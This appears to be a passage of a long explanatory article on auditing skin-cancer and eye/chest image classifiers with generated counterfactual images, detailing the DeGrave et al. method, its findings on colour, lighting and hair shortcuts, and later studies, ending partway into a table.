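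All five classifiers are convolutional networks, and dermatology has newer models. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a test of two versions of PanDerm, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks). One version takes only dermoscopic images, and an auditor with its weights could probably apply the same procedure to it. The other also takes clinical photographs and patient data, and a generator that redraws only one image would not change those.

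### The image collections

The auditors limited the task to telling melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them, such as moles and seborrhoeic keratoses (wart-like growths). They filtered three collections to include only these types of lesion.

The ISIC 2019 collection supplied 20,260 dermoscopic images. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed 13,072 of the diagnoses, and most of the others were based on expert opinion or on repeat photographs that showed no change. Most of the patients had light skin. Fitzpatrick17k supplied 889 clinical images from online atlases, with a wider range of skin tones but less reliable diagnoses. DDI, the third collection, had 282 clinical images from Stanford, all with diagnoses confirmed from tissue. It was too small to train a generator, so the auditors used it only to measure the classifiers' accuracy.

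DeGrave and colleagues tested every classifier on both dermoscopic and clinical images, including types it had never trained on. Some classifiers had trained on images from ISIC or Fitzpatrick17k. This overlap would inflate an accuracy figure, but they did not expect it to affect an analysis of which image alterations change the score. That seems reasonable, though a network could respond differently to a photograph it has memorised. DDI was the only collection none of the five could have trained on, because its images became public after the auditors obtained the classifiers.

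### Training a network to redraw lesions

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) introduced the technique that the auditors adapted, and tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays. For a classifier that detects enlarged hearts, the generated X-rays showed larger hearts as the target score rose, although nobody had specified heart size as a relevant feature when training the generator.

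The technique divides the classifier's scores into ten equal bins, numbered 0 to 9, so bin 0 covers scores from 0 to 0.1 and bin 1 covers 0.1 to 0.2. The generator G takes a real image x and a bin number c and produces a new version of the image. The classifier f should give this version a score near the middle of the bin, t(c) = c/10 + 0.05. The classifier does not change during training.

A new image must get the intended score, look like a real photograph, and still show the same lesion. Each requirement has its own loss, a number that training minimizes. In the formulas, E means the average over the training images and over randomly chosen bins.

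**Classifier loss** = E[KL(t(c) ‖ f(G(x, c)))]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. For a target p and an actual score q, it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The auditors cite a lesion that Scanoma scored at 0.82. If the generator's target is 0.05 and it returns the image unchanged, the divergence is 1.44. The benign version it eventually produced scored 0.08, which reduces the divergence to 0.007.

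With this loss alone, the generator could change the score without changing the lesion in any way a dermatologist could see, because neural networks often respond to faint patterns of noise that are invisible to people. The second loss discourages this, using another network called the discriminator.

**Realism loss** = −E[D(G(x, c))]

The discriminator D gives each image a score for how real it looks. It trains alongside the generator, with a loss of its own:

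**Discriminator loss** = E[max(0, 1 − D(x)) + max(0, 1 + D(G(x, c)))]

This loss is zero when every real image scores at least 1 and every generated image scores −1 or less. The generator's realism loss falls as its images score higher, so the two networks train against each other, hence the name "generative adversarial network". As the discriminator gets better at spotting generated images, the generator must produce more convincing ones to lower its loss.

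A generator could satisfy both losses by producing the same realistic melanoma for every patient, so the third loss ties each new image to the original.

**Reconstruction loss** = E[‖x − G(x, b)‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), b)‖₁]

b is the bin that contains the classifier's score for the original image, and ‖ ‖₁ sums the absolute pixel differences between two images. In the first part, the generator redraws the image for the bin it is already in, which should change nothing. In the second, it alters the image and then has to turn the altered version back into the original, which it can do only if enough of the original lesion survives the alteration.

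The total loss for the generator is a weighted sum:

**Generator loss** = 1 × realism loss + 3 × reconstruction loss + 1 × classifier loss

Singla and colleagues had used a reconstruction weight of 100. At that weight, the alterations to skin lesions were too faint to see. The auditors lowered the weight in steps and chose 3 by eye, because the differences were visible and the lesion was still recognisable.

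The choice of reconstruction weight affects what an audit can find. Singla and colleagues measured its effect on faces by checking whether a face-recognition program still matched each altered face to the original person. The program matched 72.2% of the faces at a weight of 100, 5.5% at a weight of 1 and none at a weight of 0. These figures do not carry over directly to skin, especially since the auditors also changed the generator's design, but they show that a low weight can turn an altered image into a picture of something else. With a high weight, an attribute may change too little for a dermatologist to notice.

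The auditors trained a separate generator for each classifier and each of the two image collections, ten in total, all with the same settings. They replaced the original generator design, which lost fine details such as hairs, with one based on CycleGAN, an existing network for translating one kind of image into another. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002 and batches of 32 images, and trained the discriminator on five batches for every batch used to train the generator. They also randomly cropped the training images and varied their brightness to add variety, which mattered most for the small clinical collection. Training ran for 500 passes through ISIC and 10,000 passes through Fitzpatrick17k, or roughly ten million images in each case. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on a single graphics card. When the auditors retrained one generator on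 the same data, the same key attributes varied in its counterfactuals, so they used a single generator for each combination of classifier and collection.

### Preventing irrelevant changes

The most important change to the original technique is in the discriminator. In the version by Singla and colleagues, the discriminator receives the target bin as well as the image, so it tests whether the image looks like the real images in that bin. This is stricter than testing only whether the image looks real.

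Suppose doctors are more likely to place a ruler beside a suspicious mole, but rulers don't affect the classifier's score. Real images with scores above 0.9 will still show a ruler more often than other images, because more of them show suspicious moles. A discriminator that is given the score bin can learn this pattern, and the generator can then lower its realism loss by drawing a ruler into every malignant version. A dermatologist would record the ruler, and the auditors would wrongly report that the classifier relied on it.

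The auditors removed the bin from the discriminator's input, so the discriminator compares generated images with real images of every kind. Adding a ruler to the malignant versions therefore no longer helps the generator.

They checked this with an attribute that the classifier could not have learned to use. They trained a classifier on ISIC images, and only then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma image and trained two generators on the marked images, one with each type of discriminator. The generator with the original discriminator altered the dot along with the lesion, while the one with the new discriminator left the dot alone.

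This is a strong check because the right answer was known in advance, but it covers only one artificial mark. Natural attributes may be harder to separate. If dark moles nearly always occur on spotted skin in the real photographs, even the new discriminator may score a dark mole on clear skin as unrealistic. The generator might then add spots to make the image more realistic, whether or not the classifier uses them.

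### Comparing two altered versions

For the audit, the auditors used the two extreme bins to generate a benign version of each reference image, with a target score of 0.05, and a malignant version, with a target of 0.95. For the lesion that Scanoma had scored at 0.82, the actual scores were 0.08 and 0.94. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original photograph.

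A generator can leave traces on every image it produces, such as slight blurring or a shift in colour. If the dermatologists had compared a generated image with the original, they might have recorded the blurring as an attribute the classifier used. When both images come from the same generator, they share these traces, and the remaining differences are more likely to matter to the classifier. Comparing two generated images does not help with a trace that appears in only one direction, for example if the generator blurs an image more when it lightens a lesion than when it darkens one.

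The comparison also makes small effects easier to see, because the two images lie at opposite ends of the scale. An original that scores 0.82 is already close to the malignant version, so comparing those two would show very little.

### Screening the images

Each pair had to pass two checks before annotation. First, the classifier had to score the two versions on opposite sides of its decision threshold. Then both dermatologists inspected the images for visual faults, such as marks resembling water droplets, and either could reject an image.

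The auditors wanted to use the same lesions for all five classifiers, so they kept a reference image only if its counterfactuals passed for every classifier. Ninety-two clinical images met this condition, and the auditors took 100 dermoscopic images to have a similar number.

Requiring five passes makes the screen strict. If each classifier's pair had a 64% chance of passing, independently of the others, only about 11% of the reference images would survive (0.64⁵). The shared set allows direct comparison of the classifiers, because a difference between two of them can't come from different lesions. However, the results describe only lesions that all five generators could redraw convincingly. If an attribute mostly appears in images that are hard to redraw, such as those with complicated backgrounds, the audit will underestimate how often it matters.

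### Annotation by two dermatologists

Two board-certified dermatologists, Cai and Daneshjou, each with six years of experience, annotated the pairs independently. Blinding was especially important because both had co-written the study and knew its aims.

The dermatologists saw the two images side by side, labelled A and B. A computer program randomly placed the benign version on the left or the right for each pair, shuffled the lesions, and mixed the pairs from all five classifiers. The dermatologists did not know which image the classifier had scored as malignant or which classifier had produced the score.

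The dermatologists first answered the question "Which image appears most likely to represent a melanoma?" The auditors later used the answers to calculate Cohen's kappa between each dermatologist and each classifier. The dermatologists then listed every attribute that differed between images A and B and chose one of five options for each: only in A, more in A, more in B, only in B, or different in a way that has no order. The form had separate places for the lesion, the surrounding skin and anything else, to remind the dermatologists to look beyond the lesion.

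Asking for a diagnosis first may have influenced the lists. A dermatologist who has just decided that A is the melanoma may then look for signs of melanoma in A. Because the dermatologists were blinded, this wouldn't automatically favour the classifier's answer, but it could still lead them to note more familiar warning signs than unfamiliar ones. Asking for the diagnosis last would have avoided this.

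In the first stage, each dermatologist described attributes in their own words for their first 100 pairs. The team then grouped the descriptions with the dermatologists' help. For example, "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became a single attribute, the prominence of skin grooves. In the second stage, the dermatologists could choose from a menu of these attributes, which was faster, or type in new ones.

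This order let them report things nobody had expected. The final list for the dermoscopic images has 45 attributes: 29 about the lesion, 14 about the surrounding skin and two about the whole image. It includes blurriness, which would not appear on a checklist for diagnosing melanoma.

Singla and colleagues had used a narrower test with people recruited online. They trained a classifier to detect smiles on biased data in which all the smiling faces were male. They showed people the generated faces and asked whether only the smile was changing, or both the smile and the gender. The participants recognised the change of gender 12.5% of the time. The researchers already knew what the bias was and could offer it as an answer. Auditors of an unfamiliar classifier don't know which biases to list, and members of the public could not name a feature such as an atypical pigment network.

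### From notes to scores

The auditors removed the 4% of images that either dermatologist had marked as impossible to assess. They then combined the directions into two categories, counting "only in the benign version" and "more in the benign version" as benign and the corresponding pair as malignant.

For each classifier c, attribute a and direction d, the score is the proportion of all judgements that mention the attribute in that direction:

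s̄(c, a, d) = Σᵢ Σₑ s(e, c, a, d, i) / (number of images × number of experts)

Here s(e, c, a, d, i) is 1 if expert e recorded that attribute a differed in direction d for image i, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the two dermatologists each judged the same 100 pairs for one classifier, making 200 judgements. One noted pinker skin in the malignant version 30 times and the other 20 times, so the malignant score is 50/200 = 0.25. Between them, they noted pinker skin in the benign version 18 times, so the benign score is 18/200 = 0.09.

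An attribute counts as predominantly malignant if its malignant score is more than twice its benign score, and as predominantly benign if the reverse is true. In the example, 0.25 is more than twice 0.09, so pinker skin counts as predominantly malignant for this classifier. With 26 benign notes instead of 18, the benign score would be 0.13 and the malignant score would be less than twice as high. The auditors would then report that the direction varied from image to image.

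The rule prevents small differences from looking important when an attribute is common, but it offers little protection when an attribute is rare. Three notes in one direction and one in the other are enough to meet it, and four notes with random directions would meet it 62.5% of the time. The auditors reduced this problem in their main results by showing only the ten leading attributes for each image collection. They chose these by ranking the attributes by frequency for each classifier and adding up the ranks.

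Averaging the experts' scores also hides some disagreement. A score of 0.25 could mean that both dermatologists saw the attribute in a quarter of the pairs, or that one saw it in half and the other in none. Anyone repeating the audit should therefore also report each expert's scores separately, as the auditors did in their supplementary material.

Even a reliable score depends on more than how strongly an attribute affects the classifier, including how many lesions have the attribute, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist notices the change. A subtle change with a large effect on the classifier could therefore have a low score.

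### What the audit cost

The 192 reference images and five classifiers make 960 pairs. At half an hour for every 20 pairs, annotating all of them would take each dermatologist 24 hours, or 48 hours in total for the two. This does not include screening the images or grouping the descriptions.

Adding a sixth classifier would add almost five hours to each dermatologist's work if the same reference images passed the screen. Halving the number of reference images would save each dermatologist 12 hours, but rare attributes would be easier to miss.

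The computing takes longer but needs less attention. Training each generator takes a week to a month on a single graphics card, so training all ten would take ten weeks to ten months, or less if several cards share the work. The team released its trained generators and the retrained SIIM-ISIC classifier as *Dermatology AI audit* (2023), so other researchers can skip most of this step. They would still have to obtain Scanoma and SSCD themselves, because the team had no right to redistribute either app's weights.

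## Five skin-cancer classifiers: findings, checks and limits

Before they examined any altered images, DeGrave and colleagues measured how well the five classifiers could tell melanomas from benign lesions that resemble them. The results varied widely, and at least one AUC fell below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. ModelDerm, which was trained only on clinical photographs, did worst on the dermoscopic images from ISIC 2019. SIIM-ISIC did better than the other four on clinical photographs, although it was trained on none.

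DDI was the fairest test because it was the only collection that none of the classifiers could have trained on. None of the five reached a satisfactory AUC on it. The auditors suggest that DDI's wider range of skin tones and its rare diseases may be responsible. They also note that its lesions are probably harder to diagnose than average, since doctors tend to biopsy the ones they are unsure about. A dermatologist might do worse on these lesions too, so the weak results don't prove that the classifiers relied on shortcuts.

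DeGrave also finds it somewhat reassuring that most of the classifiers did better than guessing on at least some images from new sources, which suggests that they had learned some real signs of melanoma. The dermatologists' notes on the altered images support this.

### Attributes the dermatologists recorded

For every classifier and both kinds of image, the dermatologists noted a change in the lesion's darkness in more than half of the pairs, more often than any other change. The malignant version was usually darker, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where darker lesions got more benign scores.

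| Attribute | Where it appeared | Version that usually had more of it | Standing in dermatology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | All five classifiers, both kinds of image | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted warning sign |
| More colours in the lesion | All five, both kinds of image | Malignant | Accepted warning sign |
| Atypical pigment network | DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD, dermoscopic images | Malignant | Accepted warning sign |
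| Blue-white veil (blue pigment under a whitish haze) | Mainly SIIM-ISIC, dermoscopic images | Malignant | Specific sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Several classifiers | Depends on the classifier | In no diagnostic guideline |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Several classifiers | Benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in clinical ones | Not an established sign |
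| Net-like texture of the surrounding skin | Scanoma and ModelDerm, dermoscopic images | Benign | Not an established sign |
| Pinker skin | Most classifiers, mainly dermoscopic images | Depends on the classifier | Not an established sign |
| Darker surrounding skin | Mainly SIIM-ISIC, clinical images | Malignant | Not an established sign |

The classifiers differed much more in their use of the surrounding skin than in their use of the lesion. Four of the five were designed to detect melanoma, so differences in purpose explain little of this variation. Differences in training data are a more likely cause, because each dataset has its own cameras, lighting and mix of patients.

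Some of the doubtful attributes may carry real information. DeGrave cites a later study that found sun-damaged skin around melanomas more often than around benign moles. If so, a classifier that treats brown spots as a warning sign may have learned something useful that the guidelines leave out. But other classifiers treated the same spots as a sign of a benign lesion, and it is hard to see how both could be right.

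Hair and skin grooves could indicate where on the body a lesion lies, and grooves could also reflect the patient's age or sun exposure. The type of camera should not change what hair indicates. Hair's effect on the classifiers' predictions reverses between dermoscopic and clinical images, which more likely reflects differences in the parts of the body each collection covered.

Other attributes mattered mainly to one or two classifiers. In dermoscopic images, the dermatologists noted white spots for SSCD and a strawberry pattern for ModelDerm. In clinical photographs, they noted open sores for DeepDerm and Scanoma, and the shininess of the lesion for SIIM-ISIC. Shininess could be a property of the skin or a reflection from the flash.

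### Agreement between the dermatologists and the classifiers

The dermatologists had also chosen the image in each pair that looked more like melanoma. Because the version the classifier considered malignant was equally likely to be on the left or the right, chance agreement is 50%, even for a dermatologist who always picks the left image. Agreement on 40 of 100 pairs would give a kappa of −0.2. A negative kappa means the dermatologist usually picked the version the classifier considered benign.

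Both dermatologists generally agreed with four of the classifiers. Their kappas with the fifth, ModelDerm, were negative on dermoscopic images and low on clinical ones. The negative values fit the other evidence: ModelDerm had never trained on dermoscopic images, ranked them worst and treated dark pigment as a sign that a lesion was benign. These values are a strong reason not to use ModelDerm with a dermatoscope, but they are little evidence of how it performs on the photographs it was built for. The low agreement on clinical images is more worrying for its intended users.

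Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were more accurate. SIIM-ISIC, for example, had a higher AUC on Fitzpatrick17k, which it had not been trained on. Darker surrounding skin was also most prominent in SIIM-ISIC's malignant versions. So neither a high AUC nor high agreement with experts can replace a list of the attributes behind the scores.

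### Shifting the colour of 20,260 images

The auditors wanted to confirm their findings by changing one attribute at a time in real images. They judged that existing tools could not do this reliably for most attributes, such as an atypical pigment network. Colour was an exception, because a formula can change it by the same amount in every image.

They used CIELUV, a colour space that describes each pixel by its lightness (L\*) and two coordinates for its tint (u\* and v\*). The experiment had five steps:

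1. Convert an image from the usual red, green and blue values to CIELUV.
2. Add a fixed offset to u\* and v\* in every pixel, and leave the lightness alone.
3. Convert the image back, run the classifier on it and subtract the score of the original image.
4. Repeat this for all 20,260 ISIC images and average the differences.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for other tints, with offsets that lie on a circle of radius 20 around zero.

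The auditors chose the radius by eye to make the tint visible but still plausible for a photograph. To find the tint that corresponded to the dermatologists' notes, they averaged the colour difference across the pairs where a dermatologist had noted that one image was pinker. They then looked up how each classifier responded to that tint.

The classifiers' responses to the tints matched the notes. A pink tint lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as the altered images had suggested. The largest average change from any tint was a 0.17 drop in DeepDerm's scores. A drop of that size would take a melanoma's score from 0.60 to 0.43, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would then label it benign. The auditors reached similar conclusions when they repeated the experiment with two other methods of shifting colour.

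This is good evidence that the audit found a real dependence and got its direction right. It also supports the auditors' interpretation of the pinkness. The dermatologists had noticed that the pink often covered the whole image evenly, unlike inflamed skin. The colour shift works much like a digital camera's white-balance correction, so a change of camera settings could change a diagnosis. In an interview with the Allen School, DeGrave called such associations spurious and said they should not influence clinical decisions.

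The auditors tinted the lesion along with the skin around it, so the experiment can't show which of the two the classifiers responded to. To find out, the auditors could have tinted only the skin.

### One melanoma that ModelDerm missed

DeGrave and colleagues also used the altered images to examine individual errors. In one case, ModelDerm classified a dermoscopic image of a melanoma as benign. The generator's malignant version of the image shows what might have led to the right answer. Compared with the benign version, the lesion was lighter and had more colours, there was more redness, and the surrounding skin had less hair.

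A dermatologist would accept only one of these changes without reservation. More colours suggest melanoma, so a classifier might understandably miss a melanoma that lacks them. Lighter pigment should make melanoma less likely, but it made ModelDerm more likely to predict it. Redness can matter when it forms a pink rim around the lesion, but here it appeared elsewhere. Hair is probably irrelevant.

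Since all four attributes changed together, the images do not show how much each one contributed. Lighter pigment alone might have been enough for ModelDerm to recognise the melanoma, or it might have needed every change. The interpretation also changed between versions of the study. The 2023 preprint compares the redness to the strawberry pattern of actinic keratoses, precancerous patches of skin, and does not mention the number of colours. DeGrave's thesis drops the comparison and adds the number of colours. A single case can suggest what to test next, but it is weaker evidence than a pattern across a hundred lesions.

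Scanoma made a more excusable error when it classified a benign lesion as malignant because of the lesion's dark pigment and atypical network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy for the same reasons. Raising the threshold for classifying a lesion as malignant might prevent Scanoma's error but cause it to miss some melanomas. ModelDerm would instead need dermoscopic images in its training data or a warning against using it on such images.

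### Dark skin or poor lighting

In the clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference overall, and it consistently appeared in the malignant version. This could mean that the classifiers are more likely to raise a false alarm for patients with dark skin, or that they respond to dim photographs.

In some images, the dermatologists saw darkening in a ring around the lesion, which in effect made the lesion larger. In others, it appeared in areas that were already in shadow or spread evenly over all the skin. Even darkening is the hardest to interpret, because a pixel's brightness depends on both how much light reaches the skin and how much of it the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 30% of the light looks the same in a photograph as skin that reflects 60% under a lamp half as bright. The generator learns only from photographs, so it cannot separate the two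 causes, and neither can dermatologists who look at its images.

The auditors tried to separate them by changing the brightness of the clinical photographs in three ways. They multiplied the light intensities by a constant, added a constant to the lightness in CIELUV, and multiplied the lightness in a newer colour space. Unlike the colour experiments, these gave conflicting results.

One possible reason is that the methods affect contrast differently. Suppose the skin has a brightness of 60 and the lesion 30. Halving both values leaves the skin twice as bright as the lesion, but subtracting 20 from both makes it four times as bright. A classifier that responds to the contrast between lesion and skin could react differently to these two edits, even though both darken the photograph.

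The preprint presented the darker skin as an insight into how bias against dark skin might arise, and noted that SIIM-ISIC had been trained only on images of light skin. The later thesis says that the explanation remains unclear and calls for further studies, which is better supported. Even if the classifiers did give higher scores to darker skin, this alone would not explain a low AUC among patients with dark skin. If every score in that group rose by the same amount, the ranking within the group, and so its AUC, would not change. The harm would be that more benign lesions scored above the threshold.

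Both explanations are a concern for patients with dark skin. Camera makers have often tuned exposure and colour for light skin, so a classifier that is sensitive to lighting could do worse on dark skin even if it doesn't respond to skin tone. A flash can also cause reflections, which the dermatologists occasionally noted as a difference between the two versions.

The remedies differ, however. Developers could reduce a dependence on lighting with standardised photography, while a dependence on skin tone would call for more training images of dark skin. To tell the two apart, researchers could photograph the same lesions under several lamps. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a way to edit the skin around a lesion without changing the lesion. The technique is meant to make training images more varied, but it could also serve as a test. A dimmer lamp darkens both the lesion and the skin, so a classifier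 whose output changes when only the skin changes must be responding to more than overall exposure.

### Weak points in the inference

The audit's frequencies show how often the dermatologists noted a feature, which is different from how much that feature changes a classifier's score. Suppose hair appears in 10% of images and removing it changes the score by 0.4, while a faint tint affects every image but changes the score by only 0.05. The dermatologists could record the tint in every pair and the hair in at most 10% of pairs, although hair has eight times the effect where it occurs. In the audit itself, they noted pinkness most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but the auditors warn against comparing such percentages with the score changes in the colour experiment.

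The colour experiment is also the only direct check on a specific attribute that gave a clear result. For the other attributes, the audit depends on the generator changing only what affects the score. The red-dot test described earlier supports that assumption for one artificial mark. The auditors reply that most attributes are impossible to edit in isolation. This is convincing for pigment networks but less so for brown spots or hair. Someone could paint a few spots onto photographs by hand and measure how the scores change.

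Screening left only 92 clinical images and may have hidden some dependencies. An image could fail the screen because a classifier relied on something that its generator rarely changes. DeGrave suggests lesion size as an example, because similar generators struggle with large changes of shape. Size is a standard criterion for diagnosing melanoma, and the classifiers may have used it even though it isn't among the leading attributes. The same applies to features that were rare in the images, such as stitches.

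The panel had only two dermatologists, both from the research team. They usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it occurred, so the auditors recommend using the frequencies only for rough comparisons. The auditors also accept that a dermatologist with different training might have noticed other attributes or grouped them differently. More raters would show how much of the list depends on who wrote it.

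The audit does not cover combinations of attributes either. For example, hair might matter only around dark lesions, but the frequencies would not show this.

Finally, the classifiers may use patterns that dermatologists have no words for. The auditors mention that AI can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye specialists find difficult. They argue that free-text answers and a flexible generator gave the dermatologists the best chance of describing something unfamiliar. That helps with patterns people can see but would not have thought to list, though any pattern the dermatologists could not see would be missing from the results.

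### Newer models

The five classifiers are now old, and researchers have since tested newer skin-cancer models for similar problems, though with different methods.

The closest comparison is *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, by Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026). They trained 15 melanoma classifiers on ISIC 2020 images, using three network designs, and another six on the HAM10000 collection. They also built an image generator with seven controls, each meant to adjust one attribute from a standard checklist, such as pigmentation or the pigment network. Turning up the pigmentation control raised the melanoma score of all 21 classifiers. The average increase was equivalent to multiplying the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23 for the ISIC classifiers and 55 for the HAM10000 classifiers.

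Changing only the overall colour of the generated images typically changed the odds by a factor of 2 to 12, depending on the classifier, and darker images got higher melanoma scores. Newly trained classifiers, including some that use a more recent design called a vision transformer, therefore also depend on pigmentation and colour. The data overlapped with the data in the earlier audit, because the ISIC 2019 collection used there already included HAM10000.

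Rahman and colleagues added a comparison that the 2023 audit lacked. They trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so these classifiers could not have learned what distinguishes melanoma. Eleven of the 18 still responded more strongly to pigmentation than to the three other controls that worked well enough to compare. Pigmentation may just be conspicuous when changed in a picture of a mole, so its first place in the 2023 audit is weaker evidence than it appears. The size of the response was more informative than its rank. After adjusting for how widely each classifier's scores varied, the real melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones.

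The study has weaknesses that the 2023 audit avoided. No dermatologist examined the images, which were only 128 pixels wide. The controls also interfered with one another. The pigmentation control changed the blue-white veil more than it changed pigmentation, according to a second network that the researchers used to assess the images. Later analysis suggested that the veil accounted for at most 18% of the effect on the scores, but a dermatologist could have said whether the images really showed a veil.

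*DDxBasis* (2026) shows that classifiers can also learn shortcuts when they use embeddings from an unchanged foundation model. In one experiment, 90% of the melanoma training images and 5% of the others had a green dot. The classifier learned to use the dot, and its performance fell by 25.1 points when the dots were moved to the other lesions. A classifier trained without dots was unaffected. According to the paper, differences in how the skin images were taken are another potential shortcut, which fits the earlier findings about lighting and colour balance.

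Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, studied models that accept both images and text. Janizek and co-author Daneshjou had also worked on the 2023 audit. The team asked two versions of the model OpenFlamingo whether lesions in the DDI collection were benign or malignant. They used another model to identify visual concepts that might matter, then tested those concepts by editing images.

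One suggestion led the researchers to test the purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Adding purple dots to pictures of plain skin made one version of the model more likely to answer "malignant". This happened on dark skin whether or not the question came with worked examples, but on light skin only without them. A shortcut can therefore depend on how the question is asked as well as on the model, which makes a multimodal model harder to audit than a classifier that takes only an image.

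Ink was not among the leading attributes in the 2023 audit, but classifiers of that generation could depend on it. Rahman and colleagues cite a test in which ink markings reduced a certified skin-cancer network's accuracy on benign lesions from 84.1% to 45.8%. The five audited classifiers may not have shared this weakness, or few of the screened images may have had ink on them.

The other version of OpenFlamingo was less likely to call a lesion malignant when the background was a face, neck or scalp than when it was plain skin. The researchers found the scalp effect through a concept labelled "hair", which turned out to respond to pictures of scalps. This gives some support to DeGrave's suggestion that hair serves as a clue to where the lesion is. The evidence is indirect, because the earlier classifiers were a different type of model and the link between hair and benign scores was clearest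 in dermoscopic images.

Commercial models are harder to examine. Janizek and colleagues' method needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely provide. The developers of ModelDerm declined to share the weights of their latest version because they planned to sell it. Outsiders could still repeat the colour-shift experiment or add purple dots to photographs, since both tests need only the model's scores.

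## Eye and chest images reviewed by a mixed expert panel

A dermatologist can compare a skin-cancer classifier's reasons with the accepted signs of melanoma. But some medical models make predictions that no doctor makes from the same image, so there are no accepted signs to check against. For example, ophthalmologists do not estimate blood sugar from a photograph of the front of the eye, but a neural network can do so better than chance. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, audited eight classifiers, six of which make predictions of this kind. The team, mostly from Google, showed explanations of the classifiers to a panel of engineers, clinicians and social scientists.

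### Eight prediction tasks

Three of the classifiers used photographs of the front of the eye from a Los Angeles screening programme for people with diabetes. They predicted cataract, low haemoglobin (a sign of anaemia) and high HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the previous months. Another three used photographs of the retina from UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict sex, smoking and high blood pressure. The last two used chest X-rays, one to predict whether the X-ray was abnormal and the other to predict whether the patient identified as Black.

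Doctors routinely look for cataracts and abnormal X-rays, but they aren't trained to do the other six tasks from these images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that radiologists widely believe race is almost impossible to identify from a medical image. For such tasks, an expert can still name what changes in a picture, but can only suggest why the change would help the classifier.

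Lang and colleagues wanted classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to be sure that each had learned something worth explaining. Four of the eight scored below 0.8: HbA1c (0.702), smoking (0.708), blood pressure (0.778) and haemoglobin (0.791). Haemoglobin is close enough to count as "roughly 0.8", but HbA1c and smoking are not. The low scores matter little for an audit, since people also need to know what a poor classifier relies on. They matter more for the study's other aim, finding unknown signs of disease, because a weak classifier gives weak evidence that a sign is real.

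### How StylEx changes one attribute at a time

The generators in the skin-cancer audit learned to change the classifier's score, and they simultaneously altered every image feature that helped. StylEx, the generator in this study, first learns to redraw an image while keeping its score the same, and the search for attributes comes afterwards.

StylEx has an encoder E, which compresses an image x into a list of numbers, and a generator G, which turns the list back into an image. As in the skin-cancer audit, a discriminator pushes the generator towards realistic images. Two further losses keep the new image close to the original:

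**Reconstruction loss** = |x − G(E(x))| + LPIPS(x, G(E(x)))

**Classifier loss** = KL(C(x) ‖ C(G(E(x))))

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing a neural network's responses to them. C is the classifier under audit, which is fixed during training. Suppose C gives a cloudy lens a cataract score of 0.9, but the generator redraws the lens as clear and C gives the new image a score of 0.1. The reconstruction loss is small because few pixels have changed, but the classifier loss is about 1.76. To reduce it, the generator must learn to draw the details that C uses, however small they are.

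Inside the generator, 5,952 numbers called style coordinates control how each layer draws the image. Changing one of them might widen the blood vessels, for example, and leave most of the picture alone. The preprint, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), describes how the researchers searched these coordinates for each classifier:

1. Discard the first 2,048 coordinates, which tend to make coarse and unrealistic changes. This leaves 3,904.
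2. Take 1,000 images, half from each class. Raise and lower one coordinate at a time by four standard deviations, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Count the images whose score moves by more than 0.15. An image that starts at 0.40 counts if its score rises above 0.55 or falls below 0.25.
4. Keep the coordinate if it moves enough images, usually about 10% of both classes or 20% of one. The researchers adjusted this cutoff to leave around ten coordinates per classifier.
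5. Drop any coordinate whose effect has opposite directions in the two classes, because these tended to produce unrealistic images.

Forty-two coordinates passed, between three and nine for each classifier.

Separating the changes shows how much each coordinate affects the score, which the combined changes in the skin-cancer audit could not do. It also keeps a striking change from hiding a subtle one. Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex and whether they were over 60, so the researchers could check whether a coordinate that changed the main prediction also changed these.

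The separation is imperfect because a coordinate is a control inside a network and need not match a single named attribute. Sometimes several coordinates appeared to show the same change in different places, and sometimes the experts could see a change but not describe it. Four standard deviations is also a very large step: if a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, it takes an average image to a level that only about one image in 30,000 exceeds. The classifier may respond differently to such an extreme image than to ordinary variation.

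StylEx also needs images with a standard layout. Lang and colleagues warn that it can work poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where background, angle and lighting vary, so it could not simply have replaced the generators in the dermatology audit. Training one generator took eight days on four specialised chips.

### The panel's work

*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel in more detail. The panel's nine members included the AI researchers, a specialist in how people use medical devices, and two social scientists with experience in epidemiology. One radiologist covered the chest X-rays. The main text of both papers mentions one ophthalmologist, but their lists of panellists include two.

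One expert in each field first reduced the 42 attributes to 15, because the panel had no time for all of them. The panel then worked in four phases:

- The clinicians and AI researchers described each change in plain words, such as "eyelid margins become paler", and looked for a medical explanation.
- The social scientists and the device specialist read these notes, added evidence for or against them, and asked how the hospitals had collected the data.
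- The full panel proposed reasons why the attribute might help the classifier.
- The panel agreed on a summary and put the attribute in a category.

The four categories were a known association, a known association that needs more statistical work, a new association, and an association that probably reflects confounding or another bias. A confounder is a third factor linked to both the attribute and what the classifier predicts. The table lists all 15 attributes and summarizes the panel's interpretations.

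| Prediction (AUC) | What raised the score | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
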